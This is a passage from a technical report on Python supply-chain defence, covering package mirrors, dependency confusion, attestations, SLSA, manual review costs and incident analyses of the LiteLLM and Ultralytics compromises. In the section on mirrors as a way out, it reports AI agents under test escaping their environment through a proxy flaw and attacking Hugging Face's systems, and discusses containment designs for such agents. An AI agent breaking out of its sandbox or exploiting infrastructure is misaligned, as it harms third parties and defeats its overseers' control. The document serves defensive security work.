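In *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, Brabban confirmed that pip still installs a package from PyPI if the version there is higher, and reports that pip's maintainers have refused to change this. Sarahan (2024) proposed explicit priorities between indexes in *PEP 766*, which was still a draft in August 2026. In the public discussion of *PEP 766*, Sarahan calls changing pip's behaviour "too disruptive, and not likely to succeed". An older standard, PEP 708, would let projects declare which indexes legitimately carry their packages, but its acceptance is provisional until PyPI, at least one other package server and pip have all implemented it. Pip's implementation would be off by default at first.

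The installer uv, made by Astral, has a safer default. According to Astral's documentation page *Package indexes*, uv searches the indexes in order and stops at the first one that has the package. It considers only the versions on that index, even if another index has a higher one. It searches PyPI last, unless the user has removed it.

This protects an internal package only while uv can find it on the internal index. When an index reports that it doesn't have a package, uv always moves on to the next one, and no setting changes this. So if someone deletes an internal package, uv will look for the same name on PyPI. Some servers, including GitLab's, create a similar gap by forwarding unauthenticated requests to a public index such as PyPI. Because uv tries without credentials first, it can receive a public package and never send the credentials needed for the internal one. Setting `authenticate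 = "always"` for the internal index makes uv send credentials from the start.

For torchtriton to work, the installer had to search two places for one name, and a stranger had to be able to publish that name in one of them. The most reliable configuration therefore gives the installer a single index and makes the server behind it decide where each name comes from:

- In pip, set `index-url` to the mirror and remove every `extra-index-url`. These can also be in environment variables and in projects' requirements files.
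- In uv, define the mirror as an index with `default = true`, which removes PyPI from the search.
- On the server, assign each internal name to the internal store and never look for it elsewhere.

The server needs a safe rule for choosing between internal and public packages. If it merges them into one list and offers the highest version, dependency confusion can still happen, but on the server instead of the laptop.

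### Building the mirror in order

The order below lets a company find out what the mirror will break before it starts blocking anything.

1. Choose the scope. The inventory shows which registries and vendor indexes the company uses. Begin with one language and with the release pipelines, which hold the credentials that attackers have wanted most.

2. Reserve the internal names. List every package the company has written and enter the names in the server's rule. Devpi, an open-source server, does this by default: once a name exists on an internal index, it ignores the public package of that name unless an administrator allows it. A contributor to the forum thread *Dependency notation including the index URL*, whose employer had used devpi for more than five years, found that a public project had taken one of the company's private names. It did no harm there. Placeholder packages on PyPI protect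 people who install without the mirror, and the PyTorch forum thread describes them as common practice, including at Nvidia. But they reveal internal names, and PyPI's rules allow it to remove empty projects as squatting, so they should only be a backup. adamcysec suggests starting every internal name with the company's own, which at least makes an accidental clash unlikely.

3. Route every client through the mirror. Put its address in the machine-wide settings of each installer, the base container images, the pipeline templates and the environments where coding agents work. Lockfiles need attention too, because uv's records the address of each file. A lockfile made against PyPI can therefore send installs back to PyPI. Rebuild it through the mirror with the versions unchanged and compare the hashes, which should be the same unless the mirror holds rebuilt packages.

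4. Block direct access to the public registries. Spend two weeks watching the firewall's logs first, to find the clients that step 3 missed. PyPI serves its index pages and its files from different hosts, and the block has to cover both, along with the vendors' indexes. Then try to install from PyPI on an ordinary laptop, which should fail. Brabban has also published harmless test packages that show whether a configuration is open to dependency confusion. The block leaves one opening, because pip can install straight from a Git repository and few companies can block GitHub.

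5. Add the cooldown and the malware rules. The server should hide versions less than seven days old and refuse any that a public malware database lists. It has to count from the time of upload to the public registry, not from when the mirror fetched the file. The company's own packages need an exemption. If the mirror passes on upload times, keep the cooldown in the installers as a second barrier. If it doesn't, uv allows an administrator to switch off the cooldown for that index, and the server's rule is then the only one.

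6. Log every download with the time, machine, user or job, package, version and hash. Keep the logs on another system, so that an intruder on the mirror can't edit them. They will show who first fetched a malicious release, but they miss reinstallations from a machine's own cache, which send no request to the mirror.

7. Provide a route for exceptions. An engineer who requests an exception for one group of machines should get an answer within a working day. Urgent security fixes need an answer within the hour, from somebody who is on call.

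### One request through the finished mirror

Suppose an automated job had requested LiteLLM from such a mirror at noon UTC on 24 March 2026, without specifying a version. By then, the malicious version 1.82.7 had been on PyPI for 81 minutes.

Pip requests LiteLLM's page from the mirror. The mirror doesn't find the name in its list of internal packages, so it fetches the page from PyPI. That page lists every file with its hash and upload time. The mirror removes all files less than seven days old from the page, including both malicious versions, and sends the rest to pip.

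Pip picks the newest remaining version and requests its file. If the mirror has no copy, it downloads one from PyPI, checks its hash against the one on PyPI's page, looks the version up in the malware database and stores the file. It then adds a line to the log and sends the file to pip, which installs it. Pip repeats this process for every dependency, so the same rules apply to a malicious release further down the tree.

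Another job might have a lockfile that names version 1.82.8 because an engineer made it at home that morning, outside the mirror. An installer working from a lockfile may request the file directly without reading the page. If the server only hides new versions from its pages, the installer will still download the malware, so the server has to apply the cooldown to the files as well. The job then stops with an error, which should explain the rule and give the address of the exceptions form. An engineer who sees only "not found" will probably assume that the mirror is broken and look for a way around it.

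### GPU packages and hardware variants

Packages for GPUs can be very large. PyPI's standard limit is 100 megabytes per file, and projects have to ask for more. Suppose a vendor publishes a one-gigabyte wheel for each combination of three CUDA versions, four Python versions and two types of processor. Each release then takes up 24 gigabytes, and a month of nightly builds takes up about 720 gigabytes. A proxy stores only the combinations that somebody has requested, which may be two or three. It should also delete nightly builds after a few weeks.

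Traffic can be a bigger problem than storage. If 500 machines each install a one-gigabyte wheel at the start of a training run, the mirror has to send 500 gigabytes, which takes nearly seven minutes over a 10-gigabit connection at full speed. Installing the packages once in a container image and distributing the image avoids most of the repeated work and guarantees that all the machines run the same code.

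Hardware variants make it dangerous to merge indexes. When pip finds the same version in several indexes, it treats the copies as interchangeable. *PEP 766* points out that this is often wrong, because some indexes carry builds for special hardware. PyTorch marks these builds with a label after the version number, such as `+cu130` for CUDA 13.0 or `+rocm` and a number for AMD's platform. Python sorts these labels alphabetically, so ROCm builds rank above CUDA builds. If a server merged PyTorch's CUDA and ROCm indexes, pip would choose the AMD build even on a machine with an Nvidia card.

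The mirror should instead offer a separate index for each variant, all on the same server. In uv, a project can assign torch to the CUDA index and mark that index `explicit = true`, so that uv takes nothing else from it. Without that setting, uv might find an old copy of another package on the vendor's index and never check for newer versions elsewhere. The project has to define the index in its own configuration file, because uv ignores machine-wide definitions for this purpose. Each project file therefore needs the mirror's address instead of PyTorch's, and a template keeps engineers from getting this wrong.

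PyTorch's package index returns an HTTP 403 ("Forbidden") error when it lacks a package. The package manager uv makes an exception for that index and keeps searching, but it stops if any other index returns the same error. If a mirror passes on PyTorch's 403 from its own address, installs may therefore fail until an administrator configures uv to ignore that code.

### Models and isolated clusters

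Blocking the public registries doesn't block model downloads. The small vLLM service from the beginning of this report fetches its model from Hugging Face when it starts. If the company blocks Hugging Face too, the service will fail unless the mirror provides the model. Artifactory and Nexus can proxy Hugging Face, whose client library reads the server's address from the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting. Each request should name an exact commit of the model's repository, as with pipeline add-ons.

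Models need their own storage rules. A model with 600 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 600 gigabytes, as much as hundreds of large Python wheels. Deleting the least recently used files when storage reaches a limit may suit models, which a company can usually download again. The same rule applied to packages could delete the only remaining copy of a version that an old project needs.

Someone has to transfer packages to a cluster that has no internet connection. The simplest method starts with a connected machine running the same container image as the cluster, so that pip chooses files for the right system. An engineer downloads everything in the lockfile through the mirror, scans the folder and copies it to a drive or a one-way transfer system. On the cluster, pip checks the hashes again and installs with `--no-index --find-links`, which makes it use only that folder. The folder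 doesn't record when publishers uploaded the files, so the cooldown has to happen before the transfer. The lockfile should travel separately from the packages, since anyone able to alter both could make the hashes match.

Each transfer to an isolated cluster should include the security fixes released since the last one. Isolation makes it harder for outsiders to exploit a flaw, but the cluster can still process malicious input, such as training data crafted to exploit the library that reads it.

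### How mirrors fail

A mirror can keep malware long after the public registry has removed it. If a proxy without a cooldown had fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8 at noon, PyPI's quarantine an hour later would not have deleted the proxy's copy. The release was available on PyPI for two and a half hours, but the proxy could have kept serving it for months, leaving a company with a badly run proxy worse off than one with none.

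To prevent this, a daily job should compare every stored file with the public registry's current list and with the malware databases. Bandersnatch has a command for checking against the registry, `bandersnatch verify --delete`. Maintainers also delete releases for ordinary reasons, so the mirror should block any file missing from the registry and flag it for review. Caches on individual machines need clearing too, because PyPI's caching instructions let installers keep a downloaded file for 365 million seconds, or more than 11 years, and uv follows them. A company can test the whole procedure by blocking a harmless package on the mirror and checking whether anyone can still install it.

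Old, vulnerable versions are harder to notice because nothing breaks. Suppose an engineer fixes a bug in a public package and uploads the modified copy to the internal index. Under the rule that protects internal names, nobody at the company will receive the public version again. When the project's maintainers publish a security fix, installs will still succeed but won't include it. Modified copies should have a different name or an owner who follows the original project.

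According to the *Announcement* of pip 26.2, `pip list --outdated` now leaves out versions that the cooldown excludes. This is convenient for routine updates, but it can hide a security fix in its first week, so teams can't rely on it to learn about security fixes. A scheduled scan of the mirror's contents against vulnerability databases will find the flaw whether or not the fix has passed the cooldown.

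Engineers will also bypass a mirror that is too slow. They can install from a Git repository, copy a package's code into their own project, or download it at home. The mirror's logs don't record this directly, so the best test is to compare them with the inventory. If a machine has a package that the mirror never served and the company didn't write, the package came from somewhere else. Speeding up approvals is usually a better response than punishing people. If reviewers approve 95% of requests for ordinary laptops unchanged, they could let those packages in automatically after the cooldown and spend the time saved on release pipelines.

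### The mirror as a way out

A mirror is an attractive target because many machines install whatever it serves. It also accepts requests from machines the company doesn't fully trust and connects to the internet on their behalf. OpenAI found out in July 2026 that this combination can be dangerous.

OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment where they could install packages through a proxy. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, broke out through it and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Willison identifies the proxy as Artifactory. ToolsLib (2026), relaying a report by BleepingComputer, adds that OpenAI hosted the proxy itself and that OpenAI's findings are credited in eight vulnerability entries. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) disclosed the work on the flaws on 27 July.

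JFrog warns in its release notes for the repaired version, 7.161.15, that an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the server allowed anonymous access. Artifactory disables anonymous access by default, and JFrog advises against it in production. Enabling it on a mirror is tempting because laptops and pipelines can then connect without passwords. Read-only accounts for each group of machines take more work but make the logs far more useful.

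An earlier flaw in Artifactory let attackers poison the cache by getting the server to store a file of their choosing as if it came from the public registry. BeyondMachines recommended updating, disabling anonymous access and removing anonymous users' permission to add files to the cache. Lockfiles protect against this attack if their hashes came from the public registry, since the poisoned file won't match. A new lockfile made from a poisoned mirror gives no such protection, so it helps to compare its hashes with PyPI's from a separate machine.

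JFrog's 2026 advisories also include a critical flaw that could let someone bypass the login and gain administrator rights. Whoever runs a mirror needs to receive such notices and install the fixes the same day. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers when it announced the July fixes, which is a good reason for a small company to rent a mirror instead of hosting one.

The company can also split the mirror into two servers. One connects to the registries, downloads and checks packages, and writes them to storage. The other has no route to the internet; it reads from that storage and serves packages to the company's machines. An agent that took over the second server would still be unable to reach the internet. The drawback is that the mirror can't fetch a new package on demand, so the downloading server has to fetch it beforehand or work through a queue of requests. That seems acceptable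 for machines that run untrusted code. For tests of agents with strong hacking skills, a read-only folder of packages on the test machine is safer still, because it leaves no shared server to attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It designed the new controls so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) reports that by October the company was training its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, and that OpenAI's own agents tested the new barriers and found holes.

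Somebody also has to monitor the mirror. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. Good alarms are possible for a mirror because its normal behaviour is so limited. It should connect only to the registries on its list and store only files that match those registries' hashes, and administrators should rarely log in. Any departure from this should trigger a call to the person on duty.

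### What a mirror costs and achieves

OpenAI's account is the most detailed that a leading AI developer has given of trouble with a package mirror. OpenAI published it because the mirror failed, and didn't report what the mirror cost or how many malicious packages it had blocked. No AI developer seems to have published such figures, so the case for mirrors, much like the case for cooldowns, is based on reasoning from known attacks.

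A company can collect its own evidence from the mirror's logs. Each time a registry removes a malicious release, the operator can count how many requests for it the mirror blocked and how many it served. The operator should also record the hours spent on reviews and exceptions, and how long engineers waited. After a year, a company might find that its cooldown had blocked 40 requests for malicious releases, while its manual reviews had taken 300 hours and blocked none. It would then have good reason to keep the cooldown and limit reviews to its most sensitive machines.

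## Verifying who built a release

Checking hashes confirms that a mirror received the same file PyPI holds, but doesn't show whether the project's own pipeline built that file or a thief uploaded it with a stolen token. Trusted Publishing and signed attestations help distinguish the two cases, but they didn't protect LiteLLM's users in October 2026, because the malicious release came from the project's real pipeline.

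### How Trusted Publishing works

Trusted Publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, does away with the kind of stored publishing token that attackers took from LiteLLM in March 2026. For a project on GitHub it takes five steps:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which pipeline may publish the project, giving the GitHub owner, the repository and the workflow file, which defines the release job.
2. When the release job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short signed statement of which repository, workflow file and commit the job is running from.
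3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with those the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, PyPI returns a publishing token that works only for that project and expires after 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads its files with that token.

This stops attacks that depend on copying a stored token and using it later from somewhere else. It doesn't stop anyone who can change or run the registered workflow, and malicious code inside the release job can request a publishing token just as the job does.

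An attacker who takes over a maintainer's PyPI account can also still get in by registering another pipeline or creating an ordinary token. PyPI reports that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant second login factor by the end of 2025.

### What an attestation states

Trusted Publishing controls who can upload a file but gives users nothing to check when they install it. PEP 740, a Python standard that PyPI has supported since November 2024, adds attestations that users can check. Each attestation is a signed statement containing the package file's name, its hash and the type of claim. A certificate attached to the signature identifies the pipeline by repository, workflow file and commit. PyPI checks the attestation at upload and rejects it if it doesn't match the project's registered pipeline.

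The usual type of claim, "publish", means only that the named pipeline published this file. It doesn't mean anyone reviewed the code, and it doesn't list the source files used in the build.

Signing normally requires a private key, which the project has to store and a thief can copy. PEP 740 relies on Sigstore, a free signing service, to avoid storing a key. The release job creates a new pair of keys in memory and sends Sigstore the public key with its identity token from GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the key to that pipeline. The job signs the attestation and deletes the private key. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the time, so a person can confirm years later that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

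Because the signing key no longer exists after signing, nobody can steal it later. If an attacker alters the file after it is signed, for example on a mirror, it will no longer match the signed hash. Maintainers can also search the public log for signatures in their pipeline's name that they don't recognise. But if an intruder takes over the pipeline itself, Sigstore will issue a valid certificate, because the request does come from that pipeline.

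### How many projects use them

PyPI's review of 2025, the latest full year, counted more than 50,000 projects using Trusted Publishing, about 7% of the roughly 700,000 projects on PyPI at the time. More than 20% of that year's uploads came through Trusted Publishing, so these projects publish more often than most. About 17% of uploads, or roughly 660,000 files, had an attestation. LiteLLM and telnyx have since adopted Trusted Publishing, each after an attack.

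Few of those attestations protect anyone automatically. Pip and uv check hashes, but by default neither verifies an attestation or refuses a file that lacks one. An installer that required attestations would have rejected about five in six of the files uploaded in 2025. To verify an attestation, a user has to run a separate tool, such as `pypi-attestations`, and know which source repository the release should come from. Attestations have therefore been most useful to investigators so far.

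### What attestations revealed about Ultralytics

Attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics in December 2024, two on the 4th and 5th and two more on the 7th. The project was already using Trusted Publishing and its releases normally had attestations, so the attack was an early test of both.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics had valid attestations, which named the project's real repository and workflow. Investigators could set aside the theory of a stolen PyPI token, and they knew which commit to examine. The code at that commit didn't contain the cryptocurrency miner, so it must have entered during the build. The attackers had put a command into a branch name, and one of the project's automated jobs ran it. This let them plant altered files in a cache that the release job later used.

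Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched nothing in the repository, which suggested that they were uploaded from outside the pipeline. The attackers had used an old PyPI token, apparently left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. A user who required an attestation would have rejected these two releases but accepted the first pair. Any project that moves to Trusted Publishing should delete its old tokens the same day.

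### SLSA levels and reproducible builds

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of requirements for the systems that build software. It relies on provenance, a record of where, how and from what a build system produced a file.

| Build level | Requirement | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | None reliably, though it exposes mistakes | Anyone can forge the provenance |
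| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the provenance | Altering the file after the build, or passing off one built on a laptop | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | The service isolates each build and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | One build planting files in another's cache; forging provenance from inside a build | Malicious source code or build instructions |

Level 3 specifically rules out the kind of cache poisoning that the Ultralytics attackers used. None of these levels covers the source code. SLSA's newer source track covers how a project controls changes, and its highest level requires two people to agree to each change.

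Reproducible builds let users check a build without trusting the build service. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If an independent rebuild differs from the published file, somebody should find out why. To avoid detection, an attacker who tampers with the project's build machine would also have to tamper with every machine that repeats the build. Reproducible builds don't detect malicious source code, because every rebuild includes it.

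Reproducing a build is difficult because harmless differences, such as timestamps, folder names and the exact compiler version, also change the file. Debian, a Linux distribution, has worked on this for more than a decade and can now reproduce most of its packages. On PyPI, pure Python wheels are usually easy to reproduce, but large GPU libraries are not. Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and npm and ignores differences such as timestamps when it compares the results, so a company may not need to rebuild those packages itself.

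### How LiteLLM's pipeline came to publish malware

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository. The key gave access to the company's installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub. Staff soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't necessarily delete it from GitHub, and Wang's post links to the original.

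An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could submit their work, which requires only permission to propose changes to a few repositories. This token came from the organisation owner's account and nobody had limited its permissions, so it gave full control of every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when they use this type of token.

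The attacker then collected more credentials. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker took about a minute that evening to add jobs to temporary branches of two repositories and use them to capture two engineers' GitHub tokens. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. Tokens for other internal systems also leaked, and Wang reports that the attacker searched those systems mainly for keys to AI model providers.

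LiteLLM keeps its release pipeline in a separate repository called project-releaser. The attacker first tried to get a change to it approved through the normal process but failed because very few people could approve one. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the repository's protections and pushed the change directly. The altered pipeline fetched its source code from an attacker-controlled repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`, whose name differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` only by an easily missed hyphen.

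The attacker still needed approval for the release. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
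|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | Attacker disables protections and alters the pipeline |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 begins to appear on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected container images appear |
| 11:53 | Attacker starts deleting the records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
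| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the images |

The upload came 91 minutes after the first change to the pipeline. Alerting someone on call whenever an owner disables a branch's protection might have stopped the attack in that time. It was the middle of the night in California, and LiteLLM later had to wake the people who could remove the container images.

Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone, possibly the attacker, was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could reach. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

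### Why the March repairs didn't stop it

LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline seven months earlier. On 30 March, Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* listed the changes: isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing, container tags that nobody can move after publication, and signed container images.

These changes addressed the March attack. In October there was no stored publishing token to steal, so the attacker had to take over the pipeline, which left more traces. But an owner can control every repository, so keeping releases in a separate one made no difference once the owner's token was stolen. Preventing changes to existing tags didn't help either, because `v1.107.0` was a new tag. The pipeline signed the malicious images because signing was one of its normal steps.

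Two unfinished items were less important. SLSA provenance was still only planned in March, and LiteLLM's *May Townhall Updates* listed adding a workflow scanner to project-releaser as future work. The scanner looks for mistakes in pipeline definitions, so it wouldn't have prevented an owner from pushing a deliberate change.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later description doesn't support calling them independent, because a control is independent of an owner's account only if that account can't turn it off. The owner's token led to the engineers' tokens and could override the repository's protections. Wang also concedes that the token could have removed the approval rule altogether, though more conspicuously.

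The company then replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, and a week later it published an explanation of why the March work had not been enough. On 2 November it announced a trial of a version with long-term support and changes to how often it publishes releases. If fewer releases are rushed, there should be less reason to relax the approval rule.

Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its container images through Sigstore without a stored key. This is better than using a stored key, which an intruder could copy and use after losing access. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to require one exact signing identity, the `release.yml` workflow on the main branch of `BerriAI/project-releaser`. The record in Rekor would also survive if an intruder deleted LiteLLM's own job records. But the new method would probably not have caught version 1.107.0. The attacker ran the company's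 real release pipeline, so a Sigstore signature would have named the expected repository and workflow.

### What a check would have had to compare

When a project keeps its release repository separate from its source code, the publish attestation names project-releaser, where the job runs, but need not include the repository from which the job fetched the code. A user could have compared the attested name with LiteLLM's documentation letter by letter and found nothing wrong, because the lookalike name was in the pipeline's instructions.

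The certificate does include the commit of the release repository. That repository should change much less often than LiteLLM itself, so a new commit there just before a release is worth investigating. It's a weak signal, though, because engineers also change pipelines for legitimate reasons.

The published files gave much clearer evidence. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared them with the public code for the security company SafeDep and found three discrepancies:

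- The tag `v1.107.0` pointed to a commit whose own configuration gave the version as 1.108.0.
- The source distribution matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. One edit was a single added line that copied an extra folder into the finished wheels. No public commit contained that line.
- All seven wheels contained three files that weren't in the project's source code, and Python loaded two of them every time it started.

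The third discrepancy is the easiest to find because it shows in the wheel's file list. In its first notice, LiteLLM described the malware as compiled, but Singh's listing shows Python files with packed contents. A reviewer could see that these files didn't belong in the wheel without unpacking them.

The second is harder to use. Four of the five edits were harmless and also appeared in clean LiteLLM releases, because the normal pipeline makes them. A script that flagged every difference would have raised an alarm at every release, and people would soon have ignored it. A usable script has to separate the normal differences from the rest.

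The table compares how three checks would have performed against LiteLLM and Ultralytics.

| Malicious release | Is there an attestation? | Does it name the expected pipeline? | Do the files match the public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, 4 and 5 December 2024 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ultralytics, 7 December 2024 | Fails | – | Fails |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No, but earlier releases had none either | – | Fails |
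| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Passes, if the pipeline made one as usual | Passes | Fails |

Comparing files with the source is the only check that would have caught all of them. An intruder with an owner's token could still have defeated it by putting the malware in the real repository, so that the files matched the source. But the code would then have been public, and LiteLLM's engineers and outside researchers would have had a chance to notice it before the release.

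### A verification policy for LiteLLM

The evaluation team from the earlier example, which runs LiteLLM on one dedicated server, could adopt a policy like this:

> A script on the mirror checks each new LiteLLM release during the seven-day cooldown, and the evaluation lead reads the result before anyone changes the lockfile. Every file must have a valid attestation whose owner, repository, workflow file and branch exactly match those of the last approved release, without pattern matching. If the release repository's commit has changed, the lead finds out why. The release must have a tag in `BerriAI/litellm`, with the correct version number at that tag. The source distribution must match the tagged code except for the edits on the attached list, and every Python file in the wheel must match the tagged code too. The wheel may install files only in folders that the last approved release used,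 and it may not add a startup file. Any failure blocks the release, even if it contains an urgent security fix. If LiteLLM can't explain the failure, the team reports the release to PyPI.

The team needs both rules for the wheel. The rule about folders and startup files would have caught LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, but only comparing the contents would have caught 1.82.7. Neither rule covers compiled code, which LiteLLM now contains, so the team still needs the server's limits on credentials and connections.

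Before enforcing the policy, the team should run the script on the last five or six clean releases. This will show whether those releases have attestations, whether their tags normally match the published code, and which edits belong on the list. If clean releases often fail a check, the team has to adjust that check, perhaps by comparing the files with the nearest commit on the main branch instead of the tag.

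The checks are most useful when a fix can't wait for the seven-day cooldown to end, and when a release contains malware that nobody else has found by then.

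## Reviewing updates by hand and by machine

An attestation identifies the pipeline that published a release, but the release may still contain malicious code. To check for it, a team has to examine what changed since the last version it approved. People do this slowly, and scanners do it quickly but raise many false alarms, so the team has to decide which updates a person should review.

### Reviewing one update by hand

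Suppose the evaluation team wants to replace the LiteLLM version in its lockfile with a newer one. Comparing the new wheel with the approved wheel shows everything that will change on the team's server. Comparing the new wheel with the project's code on GitHub shows whether any of those changes bypassed the public repository. The reviewer needs both comparisons:

1. Download the new release without running it, on a machine that holds no credentials. `pip download --no-deps --only-binary :all:` fetches a wheel and executes nothing inside it. If the project publishes only a source distribution, download it from the registry's web page, because pip might run its build script.
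2. Unpack the new and approved wheels and compare their lists of files before reading any code. An unexpected file in an odd folder takes seconds to spot.
3. Compare the new files with the tagged code on GitHub, and start reading wherever they differ. The malware in both LiteLLM attacks was missing from the project's own repository.
4. Search the changes for the warning signs listed below.
5. Read the remaining changes with the release notes open, and ask the maintainers about anything the notes don't explain.
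6. Record the version, the hash of each file, what the reviewer compared, and the reviewer's name.

The warning signs for step 4 are:

- **Installation and startup:** a changed build script, new build tools in `pyproject.toml`, or a `.pth` or `.start` file.
- **Network access:** new addresses, or network code in a part of the package that didn't need it before.
- **Encoded data:** long runs of apparently random characters, especially if the program decodes them and executes the result.
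- **Binaries:** compiled libraries, archives, pickle files and unexplained test data.
- **Dependencies:** any package the company hasn't admitted yet.

The open-source project Aranya gives its reviewers a similar list of warning signs for updates to Rust packages. Its list also includes build scripts that download code. Many harmless packages show one of these signs. For example, LiteLLM exists to contact other companies' servers, so network code alone is weak evidence of a problem, and the reviewer looks for a new destination.

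Step 3 is sometimes impossible. bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (2026) reports that 12,716 PyPI projects declare an open-source licence but provide neither a source distribution nor a link to a repository. Without source code to compare, a reviewer has little reason to let such a package run where it could reach sensitive credentials.

Even when the files match the repository, another person may never have read them. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) traced the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. A second person had reviewed all the code in all ten updates for only 9% of the packages.

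The hashes in step 6 guard against files that a publisher adds to a version after the review. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) tells users not to rely on the 14-day limit for this yet, because no standard defines when a release is closed.

### What a full review would cost

Reading speed varies, but a team can reasonably plan on a reviewer checking 400 lines an hour for malicious code. The team also needs to know how large its packages are. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 9,127 harmless PyPI packages with a median of 288 lines and a mean of 134,148, because a few packages are enormous.

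The table applies these figures to the service with 150 packages in its lockfile, 15 of which need updating each month. It assumes that ten of the updates change 200 lines each, four change 2,000 and one changes 20,000.

| Task | Lines to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 150 packages, if each is of median size | 43,200 | 108 |
| Read all 150 packages, if their average size equals the mean | 20.1 million | 50,300 |
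| Read every changed line in a month's updates | 30,000 | 75 |
| Spend 20 minutes on file lists and warning signs for each update | – | 5 |

Reading everything once would take between three weeks and 25 years of full-time work. An AI developer's total is probably towards the upper end, because PyTorch and vLLM are far larger than the median package. Reading every update after that would take nearly half of one person's time, two thirds of it on the single largest update. Almost any team has time for the 20-minute check, though it finds only malware that leaves visible signs.

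### Sharing the work with cargo-vet

Companies that use the same packages could divide the work of reviewing them. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* manual describes cargo-vet, a tool for sharing reviews of packages written in Rust, which many Python projects use for their compiled parts. Each project keeps a text file of audits in its own repository, recording who examined which version of a package and against what criteria. When a developer adds or updates a dependency, cargo-vet rejects the change unless an audit covers it.

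An audit can cover a whole version or only the differences between two versions. Cargo-vet works out which would take less reading and shows the number of lines. It also searches audits published by well-known organisations, including Google, Mozilla and the Bytecode Alliance, according to *Cargo Sherlock* (2025). In an example from Mozilla's manual, importing another organisation's audits reduces a 2,033-line review to 17 lines. At 400 lines an hour, that cuts the review from about five hours to less than three minutes.

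Sharing audits saves more work when projects use more of the same packages. Mozilla counted 406 dependencies in Firefox, 310 in wasmtime (a program for running WebAssembly code) and 357 in the Rust compiler. The three had 107 packages in common. If the projects audited those once instead of three times, they would avoid 214 of 1,073 audits, or about a fifth, before counting packages that only two of them share. They would avoid fewer if they used different versions of the same packages.

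Reviewers can certify a package as "safe-to-run" or "safe-to-deploy". Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines a safe-to-run package as one free of surprises such as reading unrelated files or contacting untrusted servers. A safe-to-deploy package must also not introduce a serious vulnerability into software that handles untrusted input. Checking that a package is safe-to-run takes less work and rules out most of what a malicious release does.

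Anyone judging a company's use of cargo-vet should ask how many packages are on its exemptions list. When a project adopts the tool, all its existing dependencies go on that list, so the check passes on the first day even though nobody has reviewed their code. This makes the tool easy to adopt, but passing the check means little until the list shrinks.

Python has no equivalent in general use. Despite its name, pip-audit looks up known vulnerabilities, and *Adding auditing to pip* warns that it can't defend against malicious packages. At the 2026 packaging summit, Joongi Kim of the company Lablup proposed that registries display signed statements of who had scanned a package and when. These statements would share the results of scans, which are less thorough than audits. Lablup also scans its full copy of PyPI only once a month, which may be too slow, since most of the malicious releases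 described so far were gone within hours.

Python code is also harder than Rust to audit one module at a time. Mozilla explains that a reviewer can often work out the limits of what a Rust module could do without studying all of it. In Python, any module can replace functions in another while the program runs, so a small change in one package can alter the behaviour of the rest.

A Python team can still copy the method by keeping an audit file beside the lockfile and exchanging it with a few companies it trusts. The file would list the old version, the new version, the hashes and the reviewer's name. This will save the most work on large, widely used packages, which no company wants to review alone.

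### Why reviewers missed the xz backdoor

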